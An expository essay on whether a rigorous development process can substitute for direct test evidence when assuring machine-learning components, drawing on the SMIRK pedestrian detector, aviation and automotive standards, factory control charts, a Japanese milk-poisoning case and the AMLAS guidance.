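# Process-based assurance for machine learning: can a good development process replace direct evidence about the component?

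## What it means to trust a component because of how it was made

Process-based assurance means judging that a product is good enough, often safe enough, from how rigorously people developed it. Engineers have long relied on it for conventional software in aircraft, cars and industrial plant, and researchers and standards bodies are now extending it to components that use machine learning. It appeals partly because testing before release cannot show that very rare failures are rare enough, whereas an assessor can always check whether a team held its reviews and kept its records.

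Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian detector for a simulated car and described it, with a complete argument for its safety, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The system, called SMIRK, uses radar to track objects on the road ahead. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or something else. A further check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the network classifies the object as a pedestrian and the image passes the check, the car brakes at full power.

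The detector can make two dangerous kinds of error. It can miss a pedestrian, though the driver may still brake, or it can respond to a "ghost", such as an animal or a traffic cone, by triggering braking that the driver cannot counteract. The team therefore wrote numerical limits into the requirements. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. Misses must also not cluster, so in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

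To justify relying on such a detector on a real road, an engineer could run it on images that played no part in its training and count the misses. (Borg and colleagues rule out road use for SMIRK, which is only a demonstrator.) The engineer could also point to how the team worked: who reviewed the requirements, how the team produced and checked the images, and what experience the reviewers had. The central question about process-based assurance is how far a record of the team's work can replace a count of the misses.

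### Process evidence, direct evidence and the safety case

The detector is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour developers fit to data by training instead of writing it as rules. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why developers use training by asking "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules can only partly capture a human category like this, and examples have to supply the rest.

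Process evidence describes how people developed a component, including the reviews they held, the data procedures they followed and their qualifications. Direct evidence, which standards writers also call product evidence, comes from testing, analysing or operating the component itself. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) makes the same distinction, classing tests and formal verification (mathematical proof about a program's behaviour) as product evidence, and developers' qualifications and adherence to coding standards as process evidence.

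The SMIRK project produced both process evidence and direct evidence. Its process evidence includes two Fagan inspections, a formal kind of document review. Reviewers from the partner organisations individually read the requirements specification and the data specification, each from an assigned perspective, and then met to compare findings. The lead authors revised the documents, and the reviewers who had raised each issue confirmed that the revision resolved it. None of this required running the detector. The direct evidence came later, from tests on data kept out of training and tests of the whole braking system in the simulator.

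Process evidence and direct evidence are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because nearly every serious development process includes testing. If a team measures a detector's miss rate on fresh images, that rate is direct evidence about the detector. A record that the testers worked independently of the designers is process evidence, and it helps a reader judge how far to believe the miss rate.

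A safety case brings such material together as evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* quotes a definition to this effect from a British defence standard. The SMIRK safety case draws on 34 separate items, including data sets, logs, test results and the trained model. Salay and Czarnecki describe the safety case in the car industry as a documented argument that developers carried out the steps of the safety lifecycle with adequate rigour, and it includes verification and test results. Whereas the British definition requires an argument about the system, their description requires one largely about the developers' conduct, and someone who accepts that as the goal already trusts the process to some extent.

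Having a safety case does little by itself to show that a system is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, says the weaknesses of current practice include confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and treating the case as a paperwork exercise. Rushby recalls that after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

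### The safety assurance principle

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning safety from hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. Salay and Czarnecki condense its approach to software into what they call the safety assurance principle: developers who work with adequate rigour can reduce the remaining risk of a hazard from software failure to an acceptable level. The software part of the standard makes rigour concrete by listing 83 methods, from coding guidelines to integration tests. Some help engineers prevent faults, others help them find and repair faults, and fault-tolerance methods keep the remaining faults from causing failures.

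Salay and Czarnecki note that a conventional program has an error rate because it has bugs, and that a trained model has an error rate too. They say the principle focuses on the rigour that should make this rate acceptable, rather than on measuring and reducing it.

This position is defensible for conventional code. A bug is a departure from a specification, developers try to remove every bug they find, and estimating how many remain may add little to their work. The pedestrian detector's specification, by contrast, allows it to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians. Whether it misses 5% or 15% therefore determines whether it meets the specification, and only measurement can establish the true rate. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, reaches a similar view from the engineering side, concluding that safety assurance for machine learning, unlike earlier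 approaches to software, will need statistical arguments about the failures that remain.

Many of the standard's methods also cannot be used on learned components. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the recommended methods stays usable under different conditions, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If there is a specification but people cannot interpret the implementation, about a quarter of the verification methods and nearly all the testing methods remain usable. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has neither a specification nor an implementation that people can interpret.

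### How standards grade rigour

An integrity level is a grade that reflects how much harm a failure could do and determines how rigorous development must be. ISO 26262 has four levels, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 also has four, and it pairs each with a range of failure rates. For a function in continuous use, the top level corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours and one in a billion.

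The gradient is easiest to see in DO-178C, the 2011 guidance on airborne software. It consists largely of objectives that developers must achieve and document, for example that the high-level software requirements comply with the system requirements. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance and tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for each level. The software-tools vendor Rapita Systems lists the same totals and adds how many objectives require independence from the development team.

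| Software level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises unevenly from level to level. Level C adds 36 objectives to those of Level D, the largest increase. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for twelve more.

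Holloway, a NASA engineer who set out to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C, sorted its objectives by their role in an explicit argument. Of the 71 objectives at Level A, the highest level, he expected 21 to belong to the main argument that the software is correct, 36 to a separate argument about how much confidence the main one deserves, and 14 to the background. For Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, his figures were 8, 10 and 8. By this count, which he called preliminary, 26 of the 45 objectives that Level A adds to Level D support confidence, twice as many as support correctness. Not all of the confidence objectives concern process evidence, since he includes those that measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

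None of these objectives is a failure rate. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failure conditions to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and hazardous ones no more than about once in ten million, yet developers respond to the stricter limit by supplying more evidence that the software is correct, which Rushby calls a conundrum. DO-178B, the previous edition, explicitly warns that a software level does not represent a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues propose an indirect link. Further objectives raise the assessor's confidence that the software is fault-free, meaning that it has no defect that could cause the kind of failure in question and therefore cannot fail in that way. A detector with a permitted miss rate of 7% does not fit this account easily, because nobody expects it to be fault-free.

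### Replacing direct evidence or supporting it

People who trust a good process may hold either of two positions. The substitution claim is that process evidence can replace direct evidence. The support claim is that process evidence adds to direct evidence, or makes it trustworthy, without replacing it.

ISO 26262 and DO-178C both require tests, so neither relies on process alone. They come close to doing so in a situation described in *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010). Engineers assign a target failure rate to a safety function but cannot demonstrate that the software meets it. They show compliance with the standard instead, and treat that as sufficient assurance. Habli and colleagues judge that this reasoning underpins most highly prescriptive standards. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) takes a somewhat similar view. It credits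 the rigour of the DO-178 series with keeping errors out of software and so making aircraft safer, although it also recommends safety cases for learned components.

Habli and colleagues object that a "large inductive gap" separates the quality of a process from the failure rate of its product. They cite the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who observed in 2000 that the processes in IEC 61508 rest on value judgements about what each level needs, and that a team can follow them faithfully without achieving the level. Relying on compliance also replaces a failure rate, which measures how often the software goes wrong, with assurance, which is how well people know that it does not. A software engineer who reports that the team followed the process for the assigned level gives the engineer responsible for the whole vehicle or aircraft very little to use in calculating its safety.

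Their own proposal is a version of the support claim. The main argument should concern the product, and each piece of evidence in it should have a process argument explaining why that evidence should be trusted. For a set of tests, the process argument would cover whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether they generated and ran the test cases systematically, and whether each safety requirement can be traced to a test. How rigorous the process argument needs to be depends on how much the product argument relies on the evidence.

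*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which the SMIRK team followed, has much the same structure. Verification results show that the model meets its safety requirements, and arguments about data management and training add confidence.

Burton is more explicit about which kinds of evidence need to be confirmed by others. He distinguishes measured failure rates, measured properties of the model such as its robustness to small changes in the image, safeguards that act during operation, and measures that developers take during design. A balanced training set is a design measure. It may well reduce the number of missed pedestrians, but under Burton's scheme developers have to measure the model to confirm that it did. He is equally firm that failure rates from testing will typically be insufficient by themselves, so his position does not support discarding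 process evidence.

### The inference in four steps

Standards seldom spell out why compliance should make a product safe. Holloway found little or no rationale in the text of DO-178B, and Rushby suggests that the committees which write such documents work out a general safety argument in discussion and then do not record it. Anyone who wants to examine the reasoning has to reconstruct it. In its strong form, for a single component, it runs as follows:

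1. The developers followed this process.
2. Components from such processes tend to be better than other components.
3. The process is the reason why they are better.
4. Therefore this component is good enough.

An auditor can largely establish from the records whether the developers followed the process. But the records are better evidence that reviewers inspected the data specification than that they read it carefully, and Rushby distinguishes companies that embrace a standard from those that merely meet its literal requirements.

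The claim that stricter processes tend to produce better components is about groups of components. To establish it for pedestrian detectors, someone would have to compare many detectors built under strict processes with many built under looser ones. The comparison would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the process, such as the number of pedestrians missed rather than the number of reviews completed.

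Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that the process caused it. Skilled, well-funded teams may adopt strict processes and also build good detectors, and their detectors might have been just as good without the strict process. Skill would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both the choice of process and the quality of the detector. This matters for regulation because requiring a weaker team to follow the same process would not give it the same skill.

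The conclusion goes beyond the premises in two ways. First, it moves from "better", a comparison, to "good enough", a threshold. Suppose a strict process cuts the average miss rate from 20% to 10%. The process is excellent, but the average detector it produces still exceeds SMIRK's limit of 7%. Second, the conclusion moves from a tendency in a group to one member of it. The car uses the model from a single training run, which is one execution of the training procedure. Even if the miss rate averaged 5% across many runs, this model's rate could be 9%.

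The substitution claim requires every step in the chain to hold, including the final step to a threshold that nobody has measured the component against. The support claim requires only that independent testers, systematic test cases and clean data make a measured miss rate more believable. This is also a causal claim, but a narrow one, and anyone who doubts it in a given case can repeat the test on fresh images.

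## The comparison with statistical quality control in factories

Manufacturers have good reason to trust the unmeasured bolts they sell. They measure a few bolts every hour, watch for signs that the machine has changed, and infer the quality of the rest. Software engineers borrowed much of their case for process assurance from this practice, so we need to know which conditions make it work for bolts and whether learned components meet them.

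### How a control chart works

Walter Shewhart, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, sketched the modern control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the underlying idea as comparing what a process is doing today with what it did before. Even a machine in perfect order makes bolts of slightly different diameters. The chart helps an engineer distinguish this chance variation from a change with an "assignable cause", such as a worn cutting tool.

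The engineer first builds a baseline. At regular intervals, someone takes a few bolts from the line, measures them and averages the results. Shewhart's rule of thumb was not to call a process stable until at least 25 such samples of four had all been in control. The overall average of the baseline becomes the centre line of a chart, and the engineer draws control limits three standard deviations above and below it. The engineer then plots the average of each new sample and, if it falls outside the limits, looks for a cause and removes it. When nothing has changed and the averages follow a normal distribution, about one sample in 371 still falls outside the limits by chance.

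Suppose that the bolts average 10.00 mm in diameter, with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The average of four bolts varies less than a single bolt does. Its standard deviation is 0.02 divided by the square root of 4, or 0.01 mm, so the control limits are 9.97 and 10.03 mm. Three samples from one morning might look like this:

| Time | Four diameters (mm) | Average (mm) | Position on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
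| 09:00 | 10.01, 9.99, 10.02, 9.98 | 10.000 | Inside the limits |
| 10:00 | 10.03, 10.01, 10.02, 10.00 | 10.015 | Inside the limits |
| 11:00 | 10.05, 10.03, 10.04, 10.04 | 10.040 | Above the upper limit |

At eleven o'clock the engineer stops the machine and finds the worn tool. If the customer accepts any bolt between 9.92 and 10.08 mm, all twelve bolts in the table are still good, and an inspector who only sorted good bolts from bad would not yet have noticed the problem.

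### Process capability

The customer's limits differ in kind from the control limits. Control limits come from the past behaviour of the process, whereas specification limits come from what the bolt has to do. NIST warns that being in control "only means that the process is predictable in a statistical sense", and a process can be predictably bad. Engineers therefore compare the specification with the spread of the output, using a capability index:

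Cp = (upper specification limit − lower specification limit) / 6σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual bolts. For the bolts above, Cp is 0.16 divided by 0.12, or 1.33. NIST gives a reject rate of 64 per million for that value, compared with 2,700 per million when Cp is 1.00 and two per billion when it is 2.00.

These reject rates assume that diameters are normally distributed around the middle of the specification. If the average drifts to 10.04 mm, Cp stays at 1.33, but about 2.3% of the bolts are too thick. A stricter index, Cpk, divides the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit by 3σ, so it falls from 1.33 to 0.67. If a customer needed bolts between 9.98 and 10.02 mm, about 32% of the original output would fail even though the control chart showed a stable process.

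An engineer can thus use a capability index to judge whether a process's tendency is enough to meet a threshold for the product. The argument from process rigour to "good enough" lacks support for that step. The engineer needs measurements of the output to calculate the index, about 50 by the usual rule, because design reviews cannot provide a value for σ.

### Deming on inspection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught Shewhart's methods to Japanese industry after the Second World War, told manufacturers in *Out of the Crisis* to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. By the time an inspector finds a bad bolt, the factory has already paid to make it, and throwing it away does not stop the machine from making another. Deming wanted managers to improve the process until it produced few bad bolts.

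Software developers have made the same argument. In *When the River is Polluted*, Van Vleck says that people who find a polluted river should follow it upstream, testing the water, until they reach the source. Likewise, a programmer who finds a bug should ask what caused it and what allowed it to ship. Van Vleck still thinks it is important to test thoroughly before shipping.

Deming's advice concerns how to achieve quality, and a manufacturer can follow it while still measuring the output to check its quality. Control charts depend on such measurements. Deming also made an exception for products in which defects are inevitable but intolerable, such as complicated integrated circuits. For these, he saw no alternative to separating the good ones from the bad. A pedestrian detector is arguably a similar case, because its developers expect it to make errors and can tolerate only a limited number.

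Skip-lot sampling is probably the closest that factories come to accepting a good record in place of inspection. A buyer who uses it inspects every lot until a set number in a row have passed, then inspects only a randomly chosen fraction of lots. If a lot fails, the buyer goes back to inspecting every one. NIST recommends the method only for suppliers who have demonstrated very good quality. A supplier's record consists of earlier inspections of the product, and the buyer keeps adding to it.

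Inferring the quality of unmeasured bolts from measured ones requires four things:

- The factory makes many interchangeable units, so a sample can represent the rest.
- The specification is something that an inspector can measure.
- The process is stable, so the next hour's bolts resemble the last hour's.
- Someone keeps measuring the output and will notice if the process changes.

Factory quality control therefore rests on direct evidence about a sample. Engineers extend that evidence to the remaining units because they have grounds to think the process has not changed. Someone who makes the substitution claim for software wants to rely on the process in the same way, but without direct evidence about a sample.

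### From factories to software

Watts Humphrey, a former IBM executive, did much to bring the factory model into software. In 1986 he joined the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Defense Department, where he worked on a way to assess the department's software contractors. His 1988 article *Characterizing the Software Process* cited Deming's work in Japan and held that statistical control applied to software as much as to cars or cameras. He argued that repeating a process that is under control gives roughly the same result, and that getting consistently better results requires a better process.

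Humphrey's framework grew into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the institute published in 1991. It rates an organisation on five levels, from "initial", where people improvise, to "optimizing", where they use measurements to keep improving how they work. Quantitative control of the process and of product quality is required only from the fourth level. An organisation at the third level has defined and documented its way of working, but it need not use control charts or anything similar. The factory argument does not apply to an organisation that documents its process but does not control it quantitatively. Whether higher-rated organisations produced better software is a question for outcome studies.

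Engineers at IBM borrowed from the factory more completely. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (1987) describes a method in which a team builds a program in increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines, and certifies them as they accumulate. If the early certification results are poor, the team alters what the article calls the "fabrication process". Like bolt makers, Cleanroom teams use measurements of the product to judge the process. Linger explains in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that they certify a program by statistical usage testing, which means running it on inputs chosen to represent real use. In three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines each, the teams found that people could check programs by reasoning about them instead of debugging them, though the programs still went on to system tests.

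### The baby walker and the pacemaker

In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) imagine a regulator who certifies baby walkers the way regulators certify software. The manufacturer would submit its requirements, its design, a description of its manufacturing process and a review of each, along with a list of materials, a test plan and test results. The regulator would evaluate the development process and read the rest.

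Wassyng and colleagues observe that real regulators of baby walkers are extremely unlikely to evaluate the development process. These regulators check the materials for hazards, publish tests designed for baby walkers and run their own tests. One test in a US standard measures the force needed to tip a walker that has run up against an obstacle, and another simulates a child leaning over the side. Wassyng and colleagues find it strange that baby walkers must pass tests specific to the product, while regulators certify pacemakers by generic standards for software processes.

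They present product tests as fallible. The two tipping tests could not show whether a baby would fall down a staircase, so the standard later gained tests with a moving walker. Canada eventually banned baby walkers. The standard helped the health authorities reach that decision because they could be confident that the walkers met the stated requirements and that the problem was the idea of a baby walker itself.

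Wassyng and colleagues say software certifiers turned to process mainly because it is easier to evaluate than the product. Software engineers have no real consensus on which measurements of a product are essential, and even if they agreed, they might not know which measurements help to establish dependability.

Nobody can test a program completely, and software lacks the continuity of physical things. A shelf that holds ten kilograms will hold nine, but a program that handles the input 10 correctly may crash on the input 9. Since even a huge number of tests could not guarantee quality, certifiers collected supporting evidence in the hope that enough of it would amount to proof. Other fields, from manufacturing to auditing, were paying more attention to process at the time. Wassyng and colleagues think that certifiers could follow them and "appear to be achieving something worthwhile".

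Wassyng and colleagues reply that making a product and certifying it are different activities. A company needs a good process to make good software, and a certificate for that process gives a buyer evidence of the company's care and competence, but very little direct evidence about any one program. The guarantee is "a statistical one over all products", and they compare relying on it for one product to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. If a product passes the process assessment and then fails, the assessors may have been right about the process but wrong about the product. Wassyng and colleagues conclude that no improvement to process assessment could remove this shortcoming, even in principle.

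They still concede that CMM was perhaps necessary to push companies towards proper engineering methods. They also concede that certifiers will always need some idealised process, meaning an agreed set of documents that every developer must produce. But they argue that certifiers should judge the documents and the program itself, without asking how good the team's actual process was.

Their model is the redesigned shutdown software for the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. The regulator commented on the development process beforehand, but its main job was to evaluate an agreed set of deliverables. It chose a slice through the finished system and had the developers walk it through that slice. The deliverables included mathematical verification of the design against the requirements, which is direct evidence about the software.

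Their argument relies too heavily on the word "statistical". Evidence about a population is legitimate evidence about its members. If 999 in every 1,000 programs from a process were sound, a buyer would have good reason to trust the next one. But a process certificate rarely comes with such a figure, because nobody has measured the population. Tests of a single program are also statistical, since they cover only a sample of possible inputs, but every result comes from the program in question.

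Their reasons for turning to process also apply less well to learned components. Developers of a pedestrian detector already have a meaningful measure of the product, its miss rate. Estimating that rate requires test images that represent the conditions in which the car will drive, but it does not require continuity. In this respect, if its failures are common enough to count, the detector is closer to the baby walker than a conventional program is.

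### Clean pipes and contaminated milk

The title of Voas (1997), *Can clean pipes produce dirty water*, illustrates the doubt about process standards. Clean pipes still deliver dirty water if the water was dirty when it entered them. In 2000, a Japanese dairy company provided an almost literal example.

In the summer of 2000, low-fat milk and other products from the Osaka plant of Snow Brand Milk Products made 14,780 people ill. The plant held an official approval for its process under a scheme that used HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), in which a manufacturer identifies where contamination could occur, sets control points there and monitors them continuously. HACCP applies Deming's reasoning to hygiene. *乳製品製造業における HACCP 制度の現状と問題点* (Sugimura and Iizawa, 2003), a study of the scheme in dairy factories, contrasts HACCP with the older practice of testing samples of the finished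 food.

Nakao's *Mass Food Poisoning Caused by Snow Brand Dairy Products* traces the poison to another Snow Brand plant, at Taiki in Hokkaido. On 31 March a power cut stopped production, and skim milk stayed warm for hours. Bacteria multiplied in it and produced a toxin. The staff should have discarded the milk, but they turned it into powder. When some of the powder exceeded the company's limit for bacteria, they used it as raw material for a new batch, believing that sterilisation would make it safe. Heat kills the bacteria but does not destroy the toxin. The Osaka plant received powder from the new batch in June and used it to make milk products.

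The approval failed to protect consumers partly because it covered only particular products made at a particular plant. The list of eligible products that Sugimura and Iizawa reproduce includes milk, cream and yoghurt-type products but no milk powder. An assessor could have found every control point in Osaka in order without learning anything about the powder from Taiki. The scheme was also understaffed. Before the outbreak, one health ministry official handled approvals, and other staff or local authorities made the site visits. Within two weeks of the first reported illness, the ministry had 13 officials handling approvals.

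The company did not always follow its own procedures, either. Nakao reports that the approval had led dairy companies to compile manuals filling more than two thick binders per factory, and that Snow Brand's staff ignored some of the instructions, including those for cleaning valves. Yet Just Food's *Japan Snow Brand epidemic cause confirmed* reports that poor hygiene in Osaka, which investigators had blamed at first, was not the cause. An auditor who correctly identified the lapses in Osaka would still have missed the poison.

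Direct evidence also failed to reveal the danger. Taiki made 830 bags of powder on 1 April and shipped the 450 that passed tests for bacteria. Investigators later found the toxin in a stored sample of powder made that day. The tests could detect living bacteria but not the toxin the bacteria had left behind. Afterwards the ministry considered requiring plants under the scheme to test the raw material for the toxin itself.

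Inspections of the factories during the crisis did not establish whether earlier products had been safe. On 6 August Snow Brand Milk Products announced that independent organisations had spot-checked its plants for powdered milk, butter and other products and found them "all problem-free". Twelve days later the city of Osaka announced that it had found the toxin in powder made at Taiki on 10 April. Both announcements could be true, because a plant that passes inspection in August may still have made toxic powder in April.

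Matsubara (2000), in *Process certification*, drew lessons for software from the milk affair, including that process logs are easy to fake and that formal certification can do harm as well as good. He noted that milk is far easier to test than software, because laboratories can measure it physically and chemically.

One outbreak is not enough evidence to judge whether approved plants poison fewer people than others do. Japan kept HACCP, and since June 2021 the government has applied it to all food processing companies, according to *A Large Outbreak of Gastrointestinal Infections Associated with Escherichia coli*. But the case does show that approving one stage reveals little about what enters from an earlier one. A team that builds a detector on bought data, or on a model that another company trained, is in much the same position as the Osaka plant.

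### What counts as a unit in machine learning

Applying the factory inference to a learned component requires deciding what corresponds to a bolt. It could be a prediction, a training run or a version of the model, and the choice determines what kind of evidence the method yields.

The comparison with factory quality control works best when a model's predictions are treated as the manufactured parts. A pedestrian detector makes many predictions, and an engineer can mark each one right or wrong given the correct answer. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, point out that a single wrong answer usually does not reveal a bug in a trained model. The bug shows in the model's behaviour over many examples, so a requirement might be that the model misidentifies no more than 5% of vehicles on average. They recommend statistical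 control throughout a system's life, including checks after release for drift, a change in the incoming data that can make a well-tested model perform badly. An engineer could plot a detector's weekly miss rate on a control chart, as a bolt maker plots diameters.

Charting a model's predictions is difficult in practice because nobody routinely labels what a car's camera sees on the road, so many misses would go uncounted. Successive images of the same pedestrian are also far from independent, which is one reason the SMIRK team limited clusters of misses as well as their overall rate. Most importantly, such a chart measures how one particular model performs. Like measurements of bolts, it is direct evidence about the product, so it doesn't support the claim that a good process can replace such evidence.

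If each training run counts as a unit, the method does produce evidence about the process. The team would run the same training procedure many times, measure every resulting model, and calculate what share met the requirement. Shewhart's rule of 25 samples of four would require a hundred models. A team that trains only one model can't calculate a standard deviation, so it can't tell how much models from the same procedure differ.

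Successive versions of a model are easier to obtain, since a team may release several a year. But the team usually changes the training data, the network design or the training code between versions. Control charts are meant to detect changes like these, and here most versions involve at least one. A long run of good versions is some evidence about the team, as a supplier's record is in skip-lot sampling, but it gives a buyer much weaker grounds than that record does for accepting the next version untested.

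Copying creates another difference from the factory. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 bolts and each independently has a 10% chance of being bad. The expected number of bad bolts is 10,000, and the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 95, so the actual number will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300.

Suppose 10% of the runs of a training procedure produce a bad detector, meaning one whose miss rate exceeds the permitted limit. A car maker runs the procedure once and copies the resulting detector into 100,000 cars. The expected number of cars with a bad detector is again 10,000, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100,000 because every car has the same detector.

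| | Bolts | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given unit is bad | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of bad units | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 95 | 30,000 |
| What happens | Close to 10,000 are bad | None are bad (90% chance) or all are (10% chance) |

A builder who knows how often bolts fail can order spares and use more bolts in each joint. Knowing how often a training procedure fails is less useful to a car maker that installs one trained model in every car. If the failure rate is 10%, there is a one in ten chance that the whole fleet has a bad detector, and installing a second copy of the same model would not help. The rate would be more useful to a regulator overseeing hundreds of separately trained models, because the good and bad runs would begin to average out.

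Copying also lets direct evidence about one copy apply to the others. If the cars have the same cameras and software, an engineer who measures the miss rate of one copy on enough representative images has measured it for all 100,000. An engineer who measures one bolt learns little about the diameter of the next.

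## What process standards for machine learning require

Factory quality control has no ready rule for trusting a single trained model, so standards writers have had to decide for themselves what a team building a learned component should do and what evidence it should produce. Their work includes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York; the "learning assurance" that EASA is developing for aviation; and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. All three exist because older standards fit learned components badly.

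### Why the older standards do not carry over

ISO 26262 arranges software development in a V. Engineers work down the left side, turning safety goals into requirements, then a design, then code, and checking each against the one above it. They then work up the right side, testing single units, then the assembled software, then the whole against its safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this process assumes the safety requirements are complete, but nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like.

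Training examples cannot replace the missing specification. A specification covers every input, and the examples may not represent inputs outside the training set. Training does not verify the model either. It adjusts the model to fit the examples, so a good fit to them is expected.

Engineers also cannot read a neural network as they read code, which rules out inspections and walkthroughs and makes other analyses harder to interpret. If a pedestrian classifier were readable, a reviewer could find bad logic in it even without a specification, because everyone knows how to recognise a pedestrian.

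Salay and Czarnecki based their estimates of how many methods survive each of these obstacles on a simple score. They gave a method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it at a given integrity level and 2 if the standard highly recommends it. The score for that level is a fraction:

Score = total weight of the methods that remain usable / total weight of all the methods

Suppose a level highly recommends two methods and recommends a third. If only one of the highly recommended methods remains usable, the score is 2/5, or 0.40. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four integrity levels, with these results:

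| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores barely differ between integrity levels. The largest standard deviation is 0.03.

A pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and interpretability, and the table has no row for that combination. The table's figures still give bounds if we assume that a method usable under each obstacle separately is also usable under both. At most 26% of the verification methods, by weight, would then remain usable. For testing, the lack of a specification leaves 52%, and the lack of interpretability removes at most another 3 percentage points, so between 49% and 52% would remain.

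These percentages reflect how strongly the standard recommends a method, not how many faults the method finds. A team that keeps half its methods might lose most of its ability to find faults, or very little. Even so, most methods that run the component still apply when nobody can read it, and the greatest losses are among methods that depend on reading it. A standard built from the remaining methods would have to rely more heavily on direct evidence than ISO 26262 does.

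### A pedestrian detector in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* divides the work on a learned component into six stages. At the end of each, the team fills in a template for one part of the safety case. The stages run alongside development, and a bad result in one can send the team back to another. The account below follows the guidance's example of a pedestrian detector. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the last stage and adds a second example, a detector for stop signs.

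In the scoping stage, safety engineers decide which safety requirements the detector has to meet, based on the hazards of the whole vehicle, a description of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the detector's role. For example, the detector might have to identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. A second sensor or an attentive driver may reduce what the detector has to achieve. The stage produces a list of requirements that don't refer to neural networks or accuracy scores.

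**Safety requirements for the model.** The team translates that list into quantities it can measure. The detector's performance requirements might be to recognise whether a person is present in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and to locate the person to within 5 pixels. Robustness requirements state the conditions under which the detector must keep performing, such as a range of lighting and any pose a pedestrian might adopt. Domain experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely. This validates the requirements but gives no evidence yet about any actual detector.

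The stop-sign example shows how a team can derive such numbers. The team could start with how many signs a careful human driver misses per 1,000 miles, divide by the number of signs on the route, and work out how many video frames the car needs to respond in time. Paterson and colleagues arrive at a requirement to detect a sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and add limits on false detections and position errors.

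They then combine all three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, so different mixtures of errors can produce the same value. The 2021 guidance warns that a system can pass a single measure and still behave in unintended ways. The team therefore has to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets the three separate requirements, which even the most careful training cannot show.

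**Data management.** The safety requirements now determine what the data must contain. The team writes data requirements under four headings:

- relevance, meaning that the images resemble what the car's own camera will see
- completeness, meaning that they cover the expected conditions
- accuracy, which includes the correctness of the labels
- balance between the classes and conditions that matter

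Completeness quickly becomes impractical. For a road-sign recogniser, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already give 16,856 combinations. Most teams will leave gaps, which AMLAS permits if they identify the gaps and explain why the system can still be safe.

The team assembles three separate data sets. Developers train models on the first and compare them on the second. A separate group collects the third, the verification data, and keeps it hidden from the developers. While collecting it, the group tries to think of realistic ways the detector could fail. The stage produces a log of how people collected and labelled the images, a justification of the data requirements, and the results of checking the data against them. Counting the night-time images in a data set directly measures the data, but the count is still process evidence about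 the detector, because nobody has run the detector to obtain it.

**Model learning.** Developers choose a type of model, adjust its settings and train many candidates. Paterson and colleagues note that training involves chance, so every candidate is different. In their example, the team starts from a network that someone else trained for an autonomous truck, reasoning that both vehicles encounter similar scenes. The developers test the candidates on the second data set and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They hand over the chosen model, its test results and a log of their decisions and the reasons for them.

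These test results tend to make the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 50 candidates each have a true miss rate of 7% for pedestrians, and the developers test each one on 1,000 pedestrians. If the candidates' errors were independent, the lowest measured miss rate would typically be about 5%, but the candidate with that result would still have a true miss rate of 7%. This is one reason to test the chosen model again on images that weren't used to choose it.

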